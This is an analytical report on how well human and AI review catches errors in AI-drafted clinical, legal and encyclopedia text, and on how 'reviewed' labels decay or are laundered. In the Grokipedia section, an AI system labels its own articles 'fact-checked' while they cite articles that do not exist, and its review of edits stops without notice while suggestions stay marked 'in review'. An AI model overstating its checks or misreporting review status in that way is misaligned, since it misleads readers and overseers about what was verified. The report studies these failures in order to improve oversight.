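Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, had one radiologist and two trainees report on 20 chest CT scans, starting either from a standard template or from a simulated AI draft. Half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors. The finished reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with the drafts and 0.38 with the template, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study had three readers and 59 reports, so it could easily have missed a moderate harm. Several of its authors work part-time for a radiology AI company.

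These readers had the scan open beside the draft and took a median of more than seven minutes per report. They had to study the scan anyway, so checking the draft took little extra work. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, describes another study in which radiologists read chest X-rays faster and more accurately when they used AI-written preliminary reports. Reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, and the radiologists detected several findings more often. One of that study's authors worked for the AI's developer.

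In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency doctors wrote their own discharge notes for 50 cases. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases, taking a median of 32 seconds each. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and every doctor except the least experienced removed them. The doctors spent little time on review, so the error probably stood out because they had already written about the same patient, though a single error is thin evidence.

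Independent doctors, who did not know which version they were reading, scored the raw AI drafts slightly higher than the edited notes, which would have carried the "human reviewed" label. The drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, against 4.23 for the edited notes, and 4.45 for correctness, against 4.38. The edited notes were more concise, so the doctors who edited them may have cut details that the graders wanted. Both versions scored higher than the notes those doctors had written alone.

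Experts find more errors when looking for them is their whole task. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists logged errors in test reports without knowing how many each report contained. They logged an average of 1.3 errors per reading in reports with one or two planted errors and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they logged three errors in total. Some of the logged errors may not have been the planted ones, but the totals suggest that the radiologists found most of the planted errors.

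Asking reviewers to verify is not always enough, though. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and caught 44 percent of the planted errors, while objecting to 10 percent of the correct assessments. Even when they recognised a problem, they often left their own ratings unchanged.

Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers catch mistakes in AI-drafted legal documents. Williams found that existing studies measure only how often legal AI tools make them. New York's courts nonetheless adopted a model rule in March 2026 under which a signature certifies that the signer has carefully reviewed an AI-assisted filing. Software can do part of this review, since it is getting better at checking whether cited cases exist. But it cannot verify a case it has no access to, as Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying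 citations?* points out.

### Anchoring on the draft

Someone who starts from a finished answer tends to stay close to it, even when they would have reached a different one alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

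| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the images, so having the source in view does not always protect against anchoring. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got most of the misleading cases wrong. Each suggestion was a single category on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. A full paragraph may anchor readers more strongly because it also supplies reasons, or less strongly because it gives them more to disagree with.

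Anchoring can be useful if the AI is usually right. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, radiologists changed their diagnosis in 25.6 percent of cases after seeing an AI model's version. The AI helped overall, since about 81 percent of the changes improved the diagnosis, but the other 19 percent made it worse.

The obvious remedy is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the draft, as the doctors in Song and colleagues' study in effect did. But this loses most of the intended time savings. A hospital could limit it to the few facts that matter most. For example, it could ask a doctor to state which drugs the patient should stop, and only then show the AI's note.

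### What the draft leaves out

Omissions are hard to catch in review because there is no sentence to check against a source. Williams points out that a lawyer can look up an invented case, but can discover a missed precedent only by redoing the research. Omissions are also common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that they made up 54 to 86 percent of errors across three audits of AI-written clinical notes.

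The clearest evidence that omissions are harder to catch comes from AI reviewers. Fox and colleagues built pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error, and had AI models score each note against the transcript of the visit. The models identified the flawed note 79 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the design, when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50 percent. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions.

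People may not have the same weakness, or not to the same degree. Fox and colleagues note that the doctors in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, though four errors are too few to settle the matter. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, doctors who used AI summaries of patients' charts complained of missing information more often than of invented facts, so they do notice some gaps. Some gaps are also harmless, since Song and colleagues found that doctors' own notes omitted 58 percent of the items that the AI drafts had left out.

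Fox and colleagues got better results when they had the AI reviewer first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Their two versions of this method raised few false alarms, but flagged only 25 and 37 percent of the notes with omissions. A pharmacist can similarly check each drug on the patient's chart against the discharge note. She would then find a missing drug without first having to suspect an omission.

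### Errors that seldom appear

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. *The message matters* cites many laboratory studies of this effect and research that identifies it as a cause of cancers missed by expert mammogram readers. Biro and colleagues thought something similar had happened to the doctors in their study, who may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

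Older speech-recognition software may have been easier to supervise because it was often wrong. The review *For the record* reports that human reviewers cut clinically significant errors in the software's notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Its mistakes were also often obvious nonsense, whereas a language model's mistakes tend to be as fluent as the rest of the note.

Better AI does not necessarily make reviewed drafts safer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking could become more expensive as AI improves. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant when the system is more accurate.

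A fully rational reviewer would also check less. In a simple model from *Counting the Bandages*, the best amount of time to spend on a draft is

checking time = *k* × ln(*q* / *q₀*)

where *k* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *q* is the share of drafts with an error, and *q₀* is the share below which checking costs more time than it saves. In the paper's example *k* is 5 minutes and *q₀* is about 0.85 percent. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10 percent contain errors, but less than a minute if 1 percent do. In both cases, about 0.85 percent of the drafts still contain an error after review. The better AI saves the reviewer time and leaves the reviewed drafts as faulty as before. They improve only once errors become so rare that checking no longer pays.

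This assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. In the paper's experiment, when AI reviewers were told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they knew the true rate. They passed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of briefs, up from none. People may react less sharply, but staff who hear only that a tool is "highly accurate" could well check too little too.

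### How an institution can test its own label

The most direct test of whether reviewers check a draft is to plant errors in it and count how many they remove. Draft One, Axon's police-report tool, has an optional setting that inserts silly sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene, to make sure officers read the draft. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, quotes Axon's chief executive as conceding that "most agencies are saying no" to the setting. EFF found that, at least three times, a software bug had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports.

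Planting an absurd error in a draft, such as a flying squirrel, can show whether an officer read the report, but not whether they checked it. An officer who skims the text will delete the squirrel but may not notice that the report calls an amber traffic light red. Planting realistic errors as well can help separate how often officers read drafts from how often they catch such errors when they do. Suppose officers remove the squirrel from 80 of 100 drafts but correct a realistic error in only 32 of another 100. If they read both sets equally often, those who read the draft catch about 40 percent of realistic errors. Reminders to read could then raise the overall catch rate from 32 to at most 40 percent, and the department would gain more by showing the recording beside the text.

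Realistic planted errors are dangerous if they remain in the final version, so the software must hold every test draft at sign-off and restore the correct text before anyone can use it. Reviewers who know about the tests may also learn to look for the usual kinds of planted error and overlook others. But the tests could have a useful side effect, because reviewers would see errors more often.

In a blind second review, the hospital draws a random sample of signed notes and gives each to another clinician, who checks it for real errors against the chart or the recording. This clinician should not know who signed the note or what that person changed, since either could influence the verdict.

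The result depends heavily on what the second reviewer counts as an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3 percent. They instructed their AI reviewers to reject any doubtful finding. When they gave the same model a more lenient instruction on part of the material, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. A hospital therefore needs a written definition of "serious error" that stays the same from one audit to the next. Otherwise, a difference between auditors could be mistaken for a change in quality.

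Logs of time and edits are the easiest test to run because software already collects them. They are better for detecting a missing review than for confirming a real one. Nobody can read a 600-word note in four seconds, but a doctor can leave the note open for ten minutes while on the phone. Even real attention may achieve little. *Looks Fine to Me* recorded where 36 people looked while they supervised an AI coding agent.

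The 2026 study found that reviewers were often highly confident even when they missed hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it. A log of their activity would have recorded a lot of work despite the missed defects.

Edits are equally ambiguous evidence of checking. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026) reports that doctors in a pilot at UC Davis Health signed nearly 15 percent of AI-written notes without edits, and suggests treating it as a warning sign when a doctor stops editing altogether. But a correct draft needs no edits, and for each faulty message in Biro's simulation, at least a fifth of the doctors made edits without fixing the error. If a hospital set a target for edits, staff could meet it with trivial changes.

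Logs may be most useful for deciding which reviews to check. A hospital could send more of its very fast sign-offs for second review, as long as it estimates its overall error rate from a separate random sample.

### What six errors in 100 drafts would show

Suppose a hospital draws 100 notes at random from those labelled "human reviewed", and a blind second review finds serious errors in six. The best estimate of the error rate is 6 percent, but another sample of 100 would probably give a different estimate. The standard exact method gives a 95 percent range of about 2 to 13 percent. Six or fewer faulty notes would turn up less than 2.5 percent of the time if the true rate were above 13 percent, and six or more would be similarly unlikely if it were below 2 percent.

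The hospital could then explain its label like this: "A clinician signed this note. In a March audit of 100 such notes, 6 had serious errors, so the true rate is probably between 2 and 13 percent." It could not claim that at least 95 percent of reviewed notes are free of serious errors. Auditing 1,000 notes and finding serious errors in 60 would narrow the range to roughly 5 to 8 percent, but few hospitals could spare the staff to check that many.

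The range accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for errors the second reviewer misses. If the second reviewer catches 70 percent of serious errors, the best estimate rises from 6 to nearly 9 percent, and the range becomes about 3 to 18 percent. The hospital can estimate the second reviewer's catch rate by planting a few errors in the audit sample.

The audit also cannot show how much the first review helped, because the notes might have been nearly as good without it. To measure that, the hospital has to audit the unedited AI drafts as well. Even then, samples of this size could be too small to rule out that review made no difference. If 12 of 100 unedited drafts had serious errors, twice the rate in the reviewed notes, the range would be about 6 to 20 percent, which overlaps widely with the range for the reviewed notes.

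## How do labels get lost, go stale or claim too much?

A hospital that audits its "human reviewed" notes knows roughly how reliable the label is when a doctor signs them. Other people then summarise the notes, copy from them, cite them and file them elsewhere. At each step, someone can drop the label or carry it over to text that nobody checked.

Label decay happens when a label goes missing or stops being true of the item. Nobody has to intend to mislead. An editor can invalidate a label without noticing, and scientists copied wrong protein names in good faith. Kicinski removed the AI tags from Linux patches because he thought they were useless, and drug companies follow FDA drafts as if they were final because they can't wait.

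Label laundering occurs when people come to treat unreviewed material as reviewed. Some do it for advantage, as the audit firm BF Borgers did when its staff put new dates on old working papers. Most cases mix decay with laundering. A label drops off by accident, and the people who benefit from its absence are slow to restore it.

### A summary drops the caveat

In October 2002, while US politicians were debating military action against Iraq, the intelligence agencies finished a classified estimate of the country's weapons programmes and published an unclassified white paper on the same subject. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the two had nearly the same key judgments, but the public version lacked many of the caveats and some of the dissenting views.

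| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge that" Iraq has some | Iraq has some |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably 100 tons and possibly 500 | Probably a few hundred tons |
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies link them to a nuclear programme, but the Department of Energy thinks they probably have another use | Most specialists link them to a nuclear programme, but "some" do not |
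| Drone | Probably meant for biological weapons, but Air Force intelligence disagrees in a footnote | Most analysts think it is probably meant for biological weapons |

Work on the white paper had begun in May, months before anyone asked for the estimate. The official in charge advised the analyst drafting it to avoid the word "we", because it was unclear whether any agency would appear as the author. His staff later decided the draft needed a fuller summary and declassified the estimate's key judgments to use as one. When they took out "we", they also took out phrases like "we judge" and "we assess", which turned opinions into statements of fact.

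The official told the committee's staff that his advice was purely stylistic. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made clear that everything under it was an assessment. In effect, he relied on one label for a whole document, and that label is lost when someone quotes a single sentence.

Officials had a different reason for not naming the agencies that disagreed about the tubes. They feared that Iraq would learn which innocent explanation Americans found believable and use it as a cover story. The worry was reasonable, but leaving out the names meant readers could not tell that the doubters included the government's own nuclear experts. Of the four agencies that analysed all the available intelligence, two thought the tubes were for a nuclear programme and two thought they probably were not.

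Some caveats had disappeared even before the white paper, in the key judgments that summarized the classified estimate. The agencies wrote the estimate in about three weeks, though such papers normally take months. Its key judgments stated flatly that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. A CIA analyst later told the committee that this sentence should have had one of the caveats in the body of the estimate. A State Department analyst pointed out that many readers never get past the key judgments.

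The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. It is harder to say whether anyone meant to mislead. The white paper added "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" to its sentence on biological weapons, which style does not explain. But some changes weakened the public claims. The estimate called the evidence of a revived nuclear effort "compelling", while the white paper described Iraq's attempts to buy the tubes only as "of significant concern". Most changes strengthened the claims, but that is weak evidence of intent because deleting a caveat almost always strengthens a claim.

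Doubt written into the sentence itself is more likely to survive copying than doubt in a heading or an opening phrase. An earlier white paper on Iraq, from February 1998, used "we" only once but kept the uncertainty in phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably". An editor can also compare each sentence of a summary with its source and look only for missing qualifications, as the committee's staff did two years too late. When an AI summarizes an AI draft, software could do the first pass of this check.

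The public could not make this comparison because it did not have the full version. Keeping a caveat also does not improve the judgment behind it. The committee found fundamental flaws in the estimate's analysis, and a reader who saw "we judge" in every line would still not have known how likely the judgments were to be wrong.

### Citation turns a hypothesis into a fact

Scientists normally give their readers a reference to the source, which the white paper's readers lacked. A caveat can still get lost if nobody follows the reference.

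*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg collected the 242 English-language PubMed papers that addressed the claim and the 675 citations they gave in connection with it.

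He compared four papers whose experiments supported the claim with six whose experiments weakened or refuted it. The four supporting papers, all from one laboratory, received 94 percent of the 214 citations to the ten papers. Three of the other six came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients between them and found no affected muscle fibres in 28. Two more came from the same laboratory as the supporting papers, so citing authors seem to have avoided the result rather than the people who reported it.

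Later papers stated a guess about timing as fact. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" of the disease. Another paper then cited it when stating, without qualification, that the deposits come before other damage. In all, 27 papers made some version of this claim and supported it with 37 citations, nine of which were to papers that did not discuss timing.

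By 2007 the claim had 220,553 supporting "citation paths", meaning chains of one or more citations linking one paper to another. That number exaggerates the support for the claim, because paths multiply much faster than evidence. Suppose two review articles cite one experiment, and three later papers each cite both reviews. That makes eight single citations and six two-step chains, or 14 paths based on one experiment. In Greenberg's network, 95 percent of all paths ran through four review articles by a single research group.

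Many of the researchers probably did not know about the contrary results, since no review article mentioned them. But ignorance cannot explain why one laboratory never cited its own contrary finding, although its members cited other experiments on the protein 104 times. Repeating the accepted view could also help researchers get funding. Greenberg examined nine successful applications for US government research grants that relied on the claim, and eight had the same distortions, sometimes in the passage that justified the funding.

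This study covers one claim, picked by a researcher in the same field, and did not test whether the claim is true. A colleague checked the extraction of text and citations for only 17 percent of the papers. The study is good evidence of how a hypothesis can come to be treated as fact, but it does not show how often this happens. The same thing could easily happen in a patient's record if an AI scribe writes "possible penicillin allergy" in one note and the next note lists the allergy without "possible", citing the first.

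When a journal retracts a paper, it announces that readers should no longer rely on it. This is one of the strongest warnings science has, but many authors still cite retracted papers. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* describes an analysis of open-access papers in PubMed that found about 13,000 citations to already retracted papers. In biomedicine, over 94 percent of such citations do not mention the retraction. Authors sometimes have a good reason to cite a retracted paper, such as to explain why they excluded it, but they would then normally mention the retraction.

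Studies of single fields have also found that retracted articles continue to be cited. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found that, of the retracted articles with any citations, 78 percent were cited at least once after retraction and about 30 percent were cited more times after it than before. In *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*, the comparable figure for citations after retraction was 60 percent.

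Labels are sometimes missing. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* reports that only 98 of 120 sampled papers had a clear retraction notice on at least one public version. But adding the label may not help much. In *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, articles with the word "retraction" in the title had a median of one later citation, the same median as articles without it. Perhaps authors often copy references from older papers or their own files and never see the new title.

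*Micropublications* proposes a more thorough remedy, a machine-readable format that links each claim to the data and methods behind it. A reader could then trace a statement directly to the experiment that supports it. Software could find references that lead nowhere, and might warn everyone who relied on a claim when a journal retracts the paper behind it.

Someone still has to read the experiment to find out whether it supports the claim. Three papers in Greenberg's network cited a study as confirmation, although it had found no beta amyloid in three of its five patients. A link to that study would have looked as sound as any other. The format also can't show contrary evidence that an author left out.

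### A draft gets through the gate

A hypothesis may need years of citation before people treat it as fact, but a draft can become a court order as soon as it is entered on the docket, the official record of the case. Drafts became orders this way twice in the summer of 2025, in the chambers of the two federal judges who withdrew AI-assisted orders.

Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary order on 20 July 2025 that blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The court replaced the order on 23 July after the state pointed out errors. In a letter that October, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft it. Every draft in his chambers was supposed to go through several levels of review, but someone had docketed an early version that had skipped them all.

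The other case was a securities lawsuit in New Jersey, in which Judge Julien Neals's chambers issued an opinion on 30 June. In his own letter, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Again someone docketed an early draft that had skipped the standard review. Three weeks later, defence lawyers sent the court a list of errors. The errors included quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions and cases whose outcomes the opinion misstated, according to a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee (Grassley, 2025).

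Filing an unfinished draft looks like an accident, since nobody in either chambers seems to have gained from it. But the intern didn't disclose using ChatGPT, so later readers of the draft had no reason to be suspicious.

The judges made different changes:

- Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. Staff must also print all the cited cases and attach them to the final draft.
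- Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing, where he had previously only told staff about it, and strengthened his chambers' multi-level review.

Neither letter explains how the draft got onto the docket, so the changes are hard to assess. Both chambers already had several levels of review, and a draft that skipped all of them could also skip a new one. Wingate's printed cases are more promising because a missing stack of paper is easy to notice, if whoever files the order looks for it. Neals's ban addresses the source of the errors but not how they reached the docket, and the intern had already broken an unwritten version of it. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), other judges and law professors said that courts would gain more by embracing the technology.

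A more direct fix would have the docketing system reject any order that lacks the judge's attestation for that exact version. This would stop accidental filings, but not a judge who signs without reading. Courts would also need an emergency override, which staff could come to use routinely.

Both judges removed the faulty orders from public view so that nobody would cite them. The Senate Judiciary Committee published Grassley's call to restore the originals to keep the history transparent. The judges' worry has some support, since people still cite retracted papers that are marked as withdrawn. But removal makes it harder for outsiders to study what went wrong. The clerks' offices have kept copies, and a party in the Mississippi case attached the original order to a later motion.

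### A stamp covers what nobody checked

The lawyers in both cases could find the errors by reading the orders. Few people who rely on a building see its drawings, so they depend much more on the engineer's stamp.

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City collapsed during a party and killed 114 people. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the roof through the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor one. Each walkway rested on its own nuts, so the upper nuts would have held only the upper walkway. The steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, which hung the lower walkway from the upper one. The upper walkway's connections then had to hold both walkways, about twice the load.

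*Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982) estimated that the connections failed at 31 percent of the load the city's building code required them to withstand. The original arrangement would have withstood only about 60 percent, which also violated the code, but it would have held the crowd there that evening.

Hoke (2007), a lawyer for the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), and Rechtien (2014), in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, describe how the change got through:

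1. The structural engineers drew the connection only as a concept. They expected the fabricator to design it, which they said was the custom, but their drawings did not give the loads it would have to bear.
2. The fabricator assumed that the engineers had already designed the connection. It found the long rods impractical and telephoned to ask for two sets instead.
3. The project engineer agreed on the telephone and expected a written request to follow. None came.
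4. The fabricator became busy and passed the detailed drawings to an outside firm. The person who drew them thought somebody had already designed the new connection, and did no calculations.
5. The drawings went back to the engineers with a request for quick approval. A technician reviewed them without calculating the strength of the connections, and the engineer of record, who was legally responsible for the design, put his seal on the documents.

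Hoke reports that the project engineer spot-checked parts of the drawings, while Rechtien writes that neither engineer reviewed them. Either way, the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the drawings, although neither the engineers nor the fabricator had worked out whether the connection would hold. The engineers and the fabricator could each reasonably assume from the drawings that someone else had done so.

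A sketch lost its provisional status mostly through decay, because nothing on the page marked it as provisional. But the request for speed and the habit of leaving connections to others also saved people work, and people had little reason to ask questions that would slow the job down.

One response was to attach more responsibility to the seal. A state commission revoked the licences of both engineers and their firm, and in 1988 a Missouri appeals court upheld the decision. According to EJCDC, a committee that publishes standard engineering contracts, the engineers had argued that their stamp read "Reviewed" and not "Approved", but the licensing board rejected this. The court held that the seal made the engineer of record responsible for the whole project, including connections he had not designed.

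That gives an engineer a strong motive to check, but no more time to do it. The engineer of record supervised about ten associates, each with six or seven projects, so he was responsible for 60 or 70 projects at once. His firm had a policy requiring a detailed check of special connections like this one, but its staff did not follow it, and the court treated that as further evidence of negligence.

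Architects instead narrowed what their approval meant. The 1987 edition of their standard contract terms added four disclaimers about what an architect's approval "is not", according to the trade newsletter TZL. A narrower approval describes the review more accurately, but it protects the person who stamps the drawing more than the people at risk if the structure fails. If everyone narrows their approval, there may still be nobody responsible for the calculation.

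Marking unfinished work looks more useful. An older Missouri rule, published by the Missouri Secretary of State, required engineers to mark incomplete plans "Preliminary-not for construction" in an obvious place. But the Hyatt engineers considered their plans complete except for a detail that somebody else would supply. The warning needed to be on the connection itself, together with the loads. An AI draft with one unchecked dose likewise needs a warning on the dose itself, because people remove a general "draft" stamp when the rest of the document is ready.

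### "Reviewed" comes to include a check by AI

At the Hyatt, a technician's limited check passed for an engineer's. AI makes a further substitution possible, because an AI system can approve text that it or another AI system wrote.

Elon Musk's company xAI launched the encyclopedia Grokipedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Its AI model, Grok, writes the articles, many of which carry the notice "Fact-checked by Grok". PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, found that articles were often almost entirely copied from Wikipedia and that the parts that differed were prone to error. *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (Savage, 2026) reported that the entry on Savage, a journalist, cited articles that do not exist. *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News* (Savage, 2026) described how Grok later removed most of the inventions after a reader suggested a way to present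 Grok with the evidence. Grok could evidently recognise many of the errors that the earlier check had missed.

The notice makes clear who did the checking. But it overstates the check, because most readers probably associate "fact-checked" with a person who compared the article with its sources. xAI benefits from that association, since it is asking readers to trust a new encyclopedia over an established one.

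Grok also reviews proposed changes. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported that Grok had come to supply more than three-quarters of the suggestions. It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from people. These rates are some evidence that Grok doesn't simply rubber-stamp suggestions, but they don't measure how often it accepts bad suggestions or rejects good ones.

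The review then stopped without announcement. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages and found no decisions after late April. By August, 13,002 suggestions were still labeled "in review", although nothing was reviewing them. After a mass rewrite in March, the site had also begun to show many accepted edits as rejected, including some that were still in the text.

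According to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, Grokipedia's fact-checking notice gives the number of weeks since the check. An attentive reader could therefore see that a check was old. But people also see Grokipedia's claims in answers from ChatGPT and other AI systems, where the notice may not appear.

AI review may still count as real review, despite Grokipedia's failings. The argument for it is that readers care about review because reviewed items contain fewer errors. If an AI reviewer is known to reduce errors by a certain amount, its check is worth that amount, and a person's check deserves no more trust without similar evidence. In Biro's simulation, doctors caught only a third of the planted errors, so an AI reviewer that reliably caught half would have been a better check.

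This argument seems right, but a test with planted errors can overstate how many real errors an AI reviewer catches. Suppose an AI system makes ten errors in 100 drafts, and a second copy of the same system reviews them. The reviewer caught 80 percent of the planted errors in a test, so the institution expects two of the ten real errors to remain. But suppose five of the ten come from a false belief that both copies share. The reviewer misses all five and catches four of the other five, so six errors remain and its true catch rate is 40 percent. An institution therefore has to measure AI review on errors that the drafting system really makes, which people or a quite different system must first find, and repeat the measurement whenever either model changes.

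Even a well-measured AI check does not settle who is responsible for the result. The European Commission's guidelines do not accept automated review as a reason to omit the AI label, and SLSA's two-person rule counts only humans. To respect both, an institution can record AI checks separately from human review, along with the model's version, what it compared the draft with and the measured share of errors it catches. At the firm that doubled its code output, human review became less common as AI review spread, a change that would not have been visible in a single field marked "reviewed".

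## Do graded labels preserve oversight?

Supporters of graded labels want institutions to spend their reviewers' limited time where an error would do the most harm. Drafts the reviewers don't reach stay labeled as unreviewed, and an auditor can later compare the tiers to see whether review made a difference. Opponents think a bottom tier mainly gives institutions permission to release what nobody has read. They also expect readers to read less carefully when they see a higher tier, and whoever signed to be blamed for any failure.

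Much of this disagreement is about quantities, so some simple arithmetic helps.

### Sorting drafts by risk

Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 AI drafts a week, and 100 of them are high-stakes, such as dosing instructions. One draft in ten of each kind contains an error, so there are 10 serious errors and 90 minor ones. Staff have time to review 200 drafts and catch 60 percent of the errors in them.

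If reviewers pick drafts at random, each serious error has a 20 percent chance of being reviewed, and they catch 10 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.2 serious errors on average. If they review every high-stakes draft, they catch 10 × 0.6 = 6 on average.

| How staff use 200 reviews | Serious errors caught (of 10) | Minor errors caught (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| Every high-stakes draft, then 100 others at random | 6 | 6 |
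| Every high-stakes draft twice | Up to 8.4 | 0 |

The first two plans catch 12 errors each, but the second plan catches five times as many dangerous ones. The third plan reaches 8.4 only if the second reviewer is as likely to notice an error the first reviewer missed as any other error.

The gain comes from sorting the drafts by risk, not from labelling them. A hospital could get the full gain from a work queue that puts dosing instructions at the top, even if no reader saw a label. The label can help only afterwards, by showing later readers which drafts nobody reviewed.

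Imperfect sorting can still be worthwhile. If the software recognises only 70 of the 100 high-stakes drafts, and staff spread their other 130 reviews at random over the remaining drafts, they catch about 4.5 serious errors. But the drafts the software misses may be the worst. A discharge letter that fails to mention a new blood thinner looks routine, so the omission that makes it dangerous could also lead the software to give it low priority.

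### One radiologist or two

A randomised trial of 105,934 women tested graded review in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each scan (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). An AI system scored the scans of half the women for risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the scans with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score.

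*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of the scans went to a single reader. At that rate, 100 scans would need about 110 readings instead of 200, a 45 percent reduction. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a measured workload reduction of 44.2 percent and also gives the detection rates below.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
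| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found later, between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was appreciably worse, and it found that it was not. This is strong evidence that an institution can cut human review by almost half without missing more cancers, if it chooses well where to cut.

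The trial is weaker evidence for tiers themselves. The AI both sorted scans into tiers and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, and the trial did not separate the effects of these two uses. The marking may account for most or all of the extra cancers the radiologists found. A radiologist also read every scan in the lowest tier, so the result doesn't support a tier that nobody reads. The researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

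Misses are also easier to count in screening than in most institutions' work. A missed cancer is often found within a couple of years, so Gommers and colleagues could count the misses in both groups. A wrong line in a clinical note may never be found unless somebody looks for it.

### A ledger with a backlog

Keeping unreviewed material visible is a separate benefit, and a large public example shows how far it goes. Anthropic uses its Claude models to find security flaws in open-source software, and publishes how many of the findings have reached each stage of checking and repair. On 2 November, the dashboard of Anthropic (2026) gave these totals:

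| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed about 17 percent of the candidates, and maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic calls human triage "the rate limiting step". It sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unscreened findings. The dashboard rightly labels this group as possibly containing false positives, but much of the checking still moved from paid firms to maintainers, who already had more reports than they could handle.

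These labels are good, but they have not cleared the backlog. Marking a flaw "acknowledged" does not make it less useful to an attacker. A hospital with a similar display of its unreviewed notes would know how far behind it was, but would still have to hire reviewers or produce fewer drafts.

The ledger is a better model for audits than most. Under the rules in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each entry has a hash of the finding's details, and Anthropic never removes the hash. Withdrawn and duplicate entries stay on the list, marked as such. The ledger also records the severity ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer separately. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals and explained that many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates.

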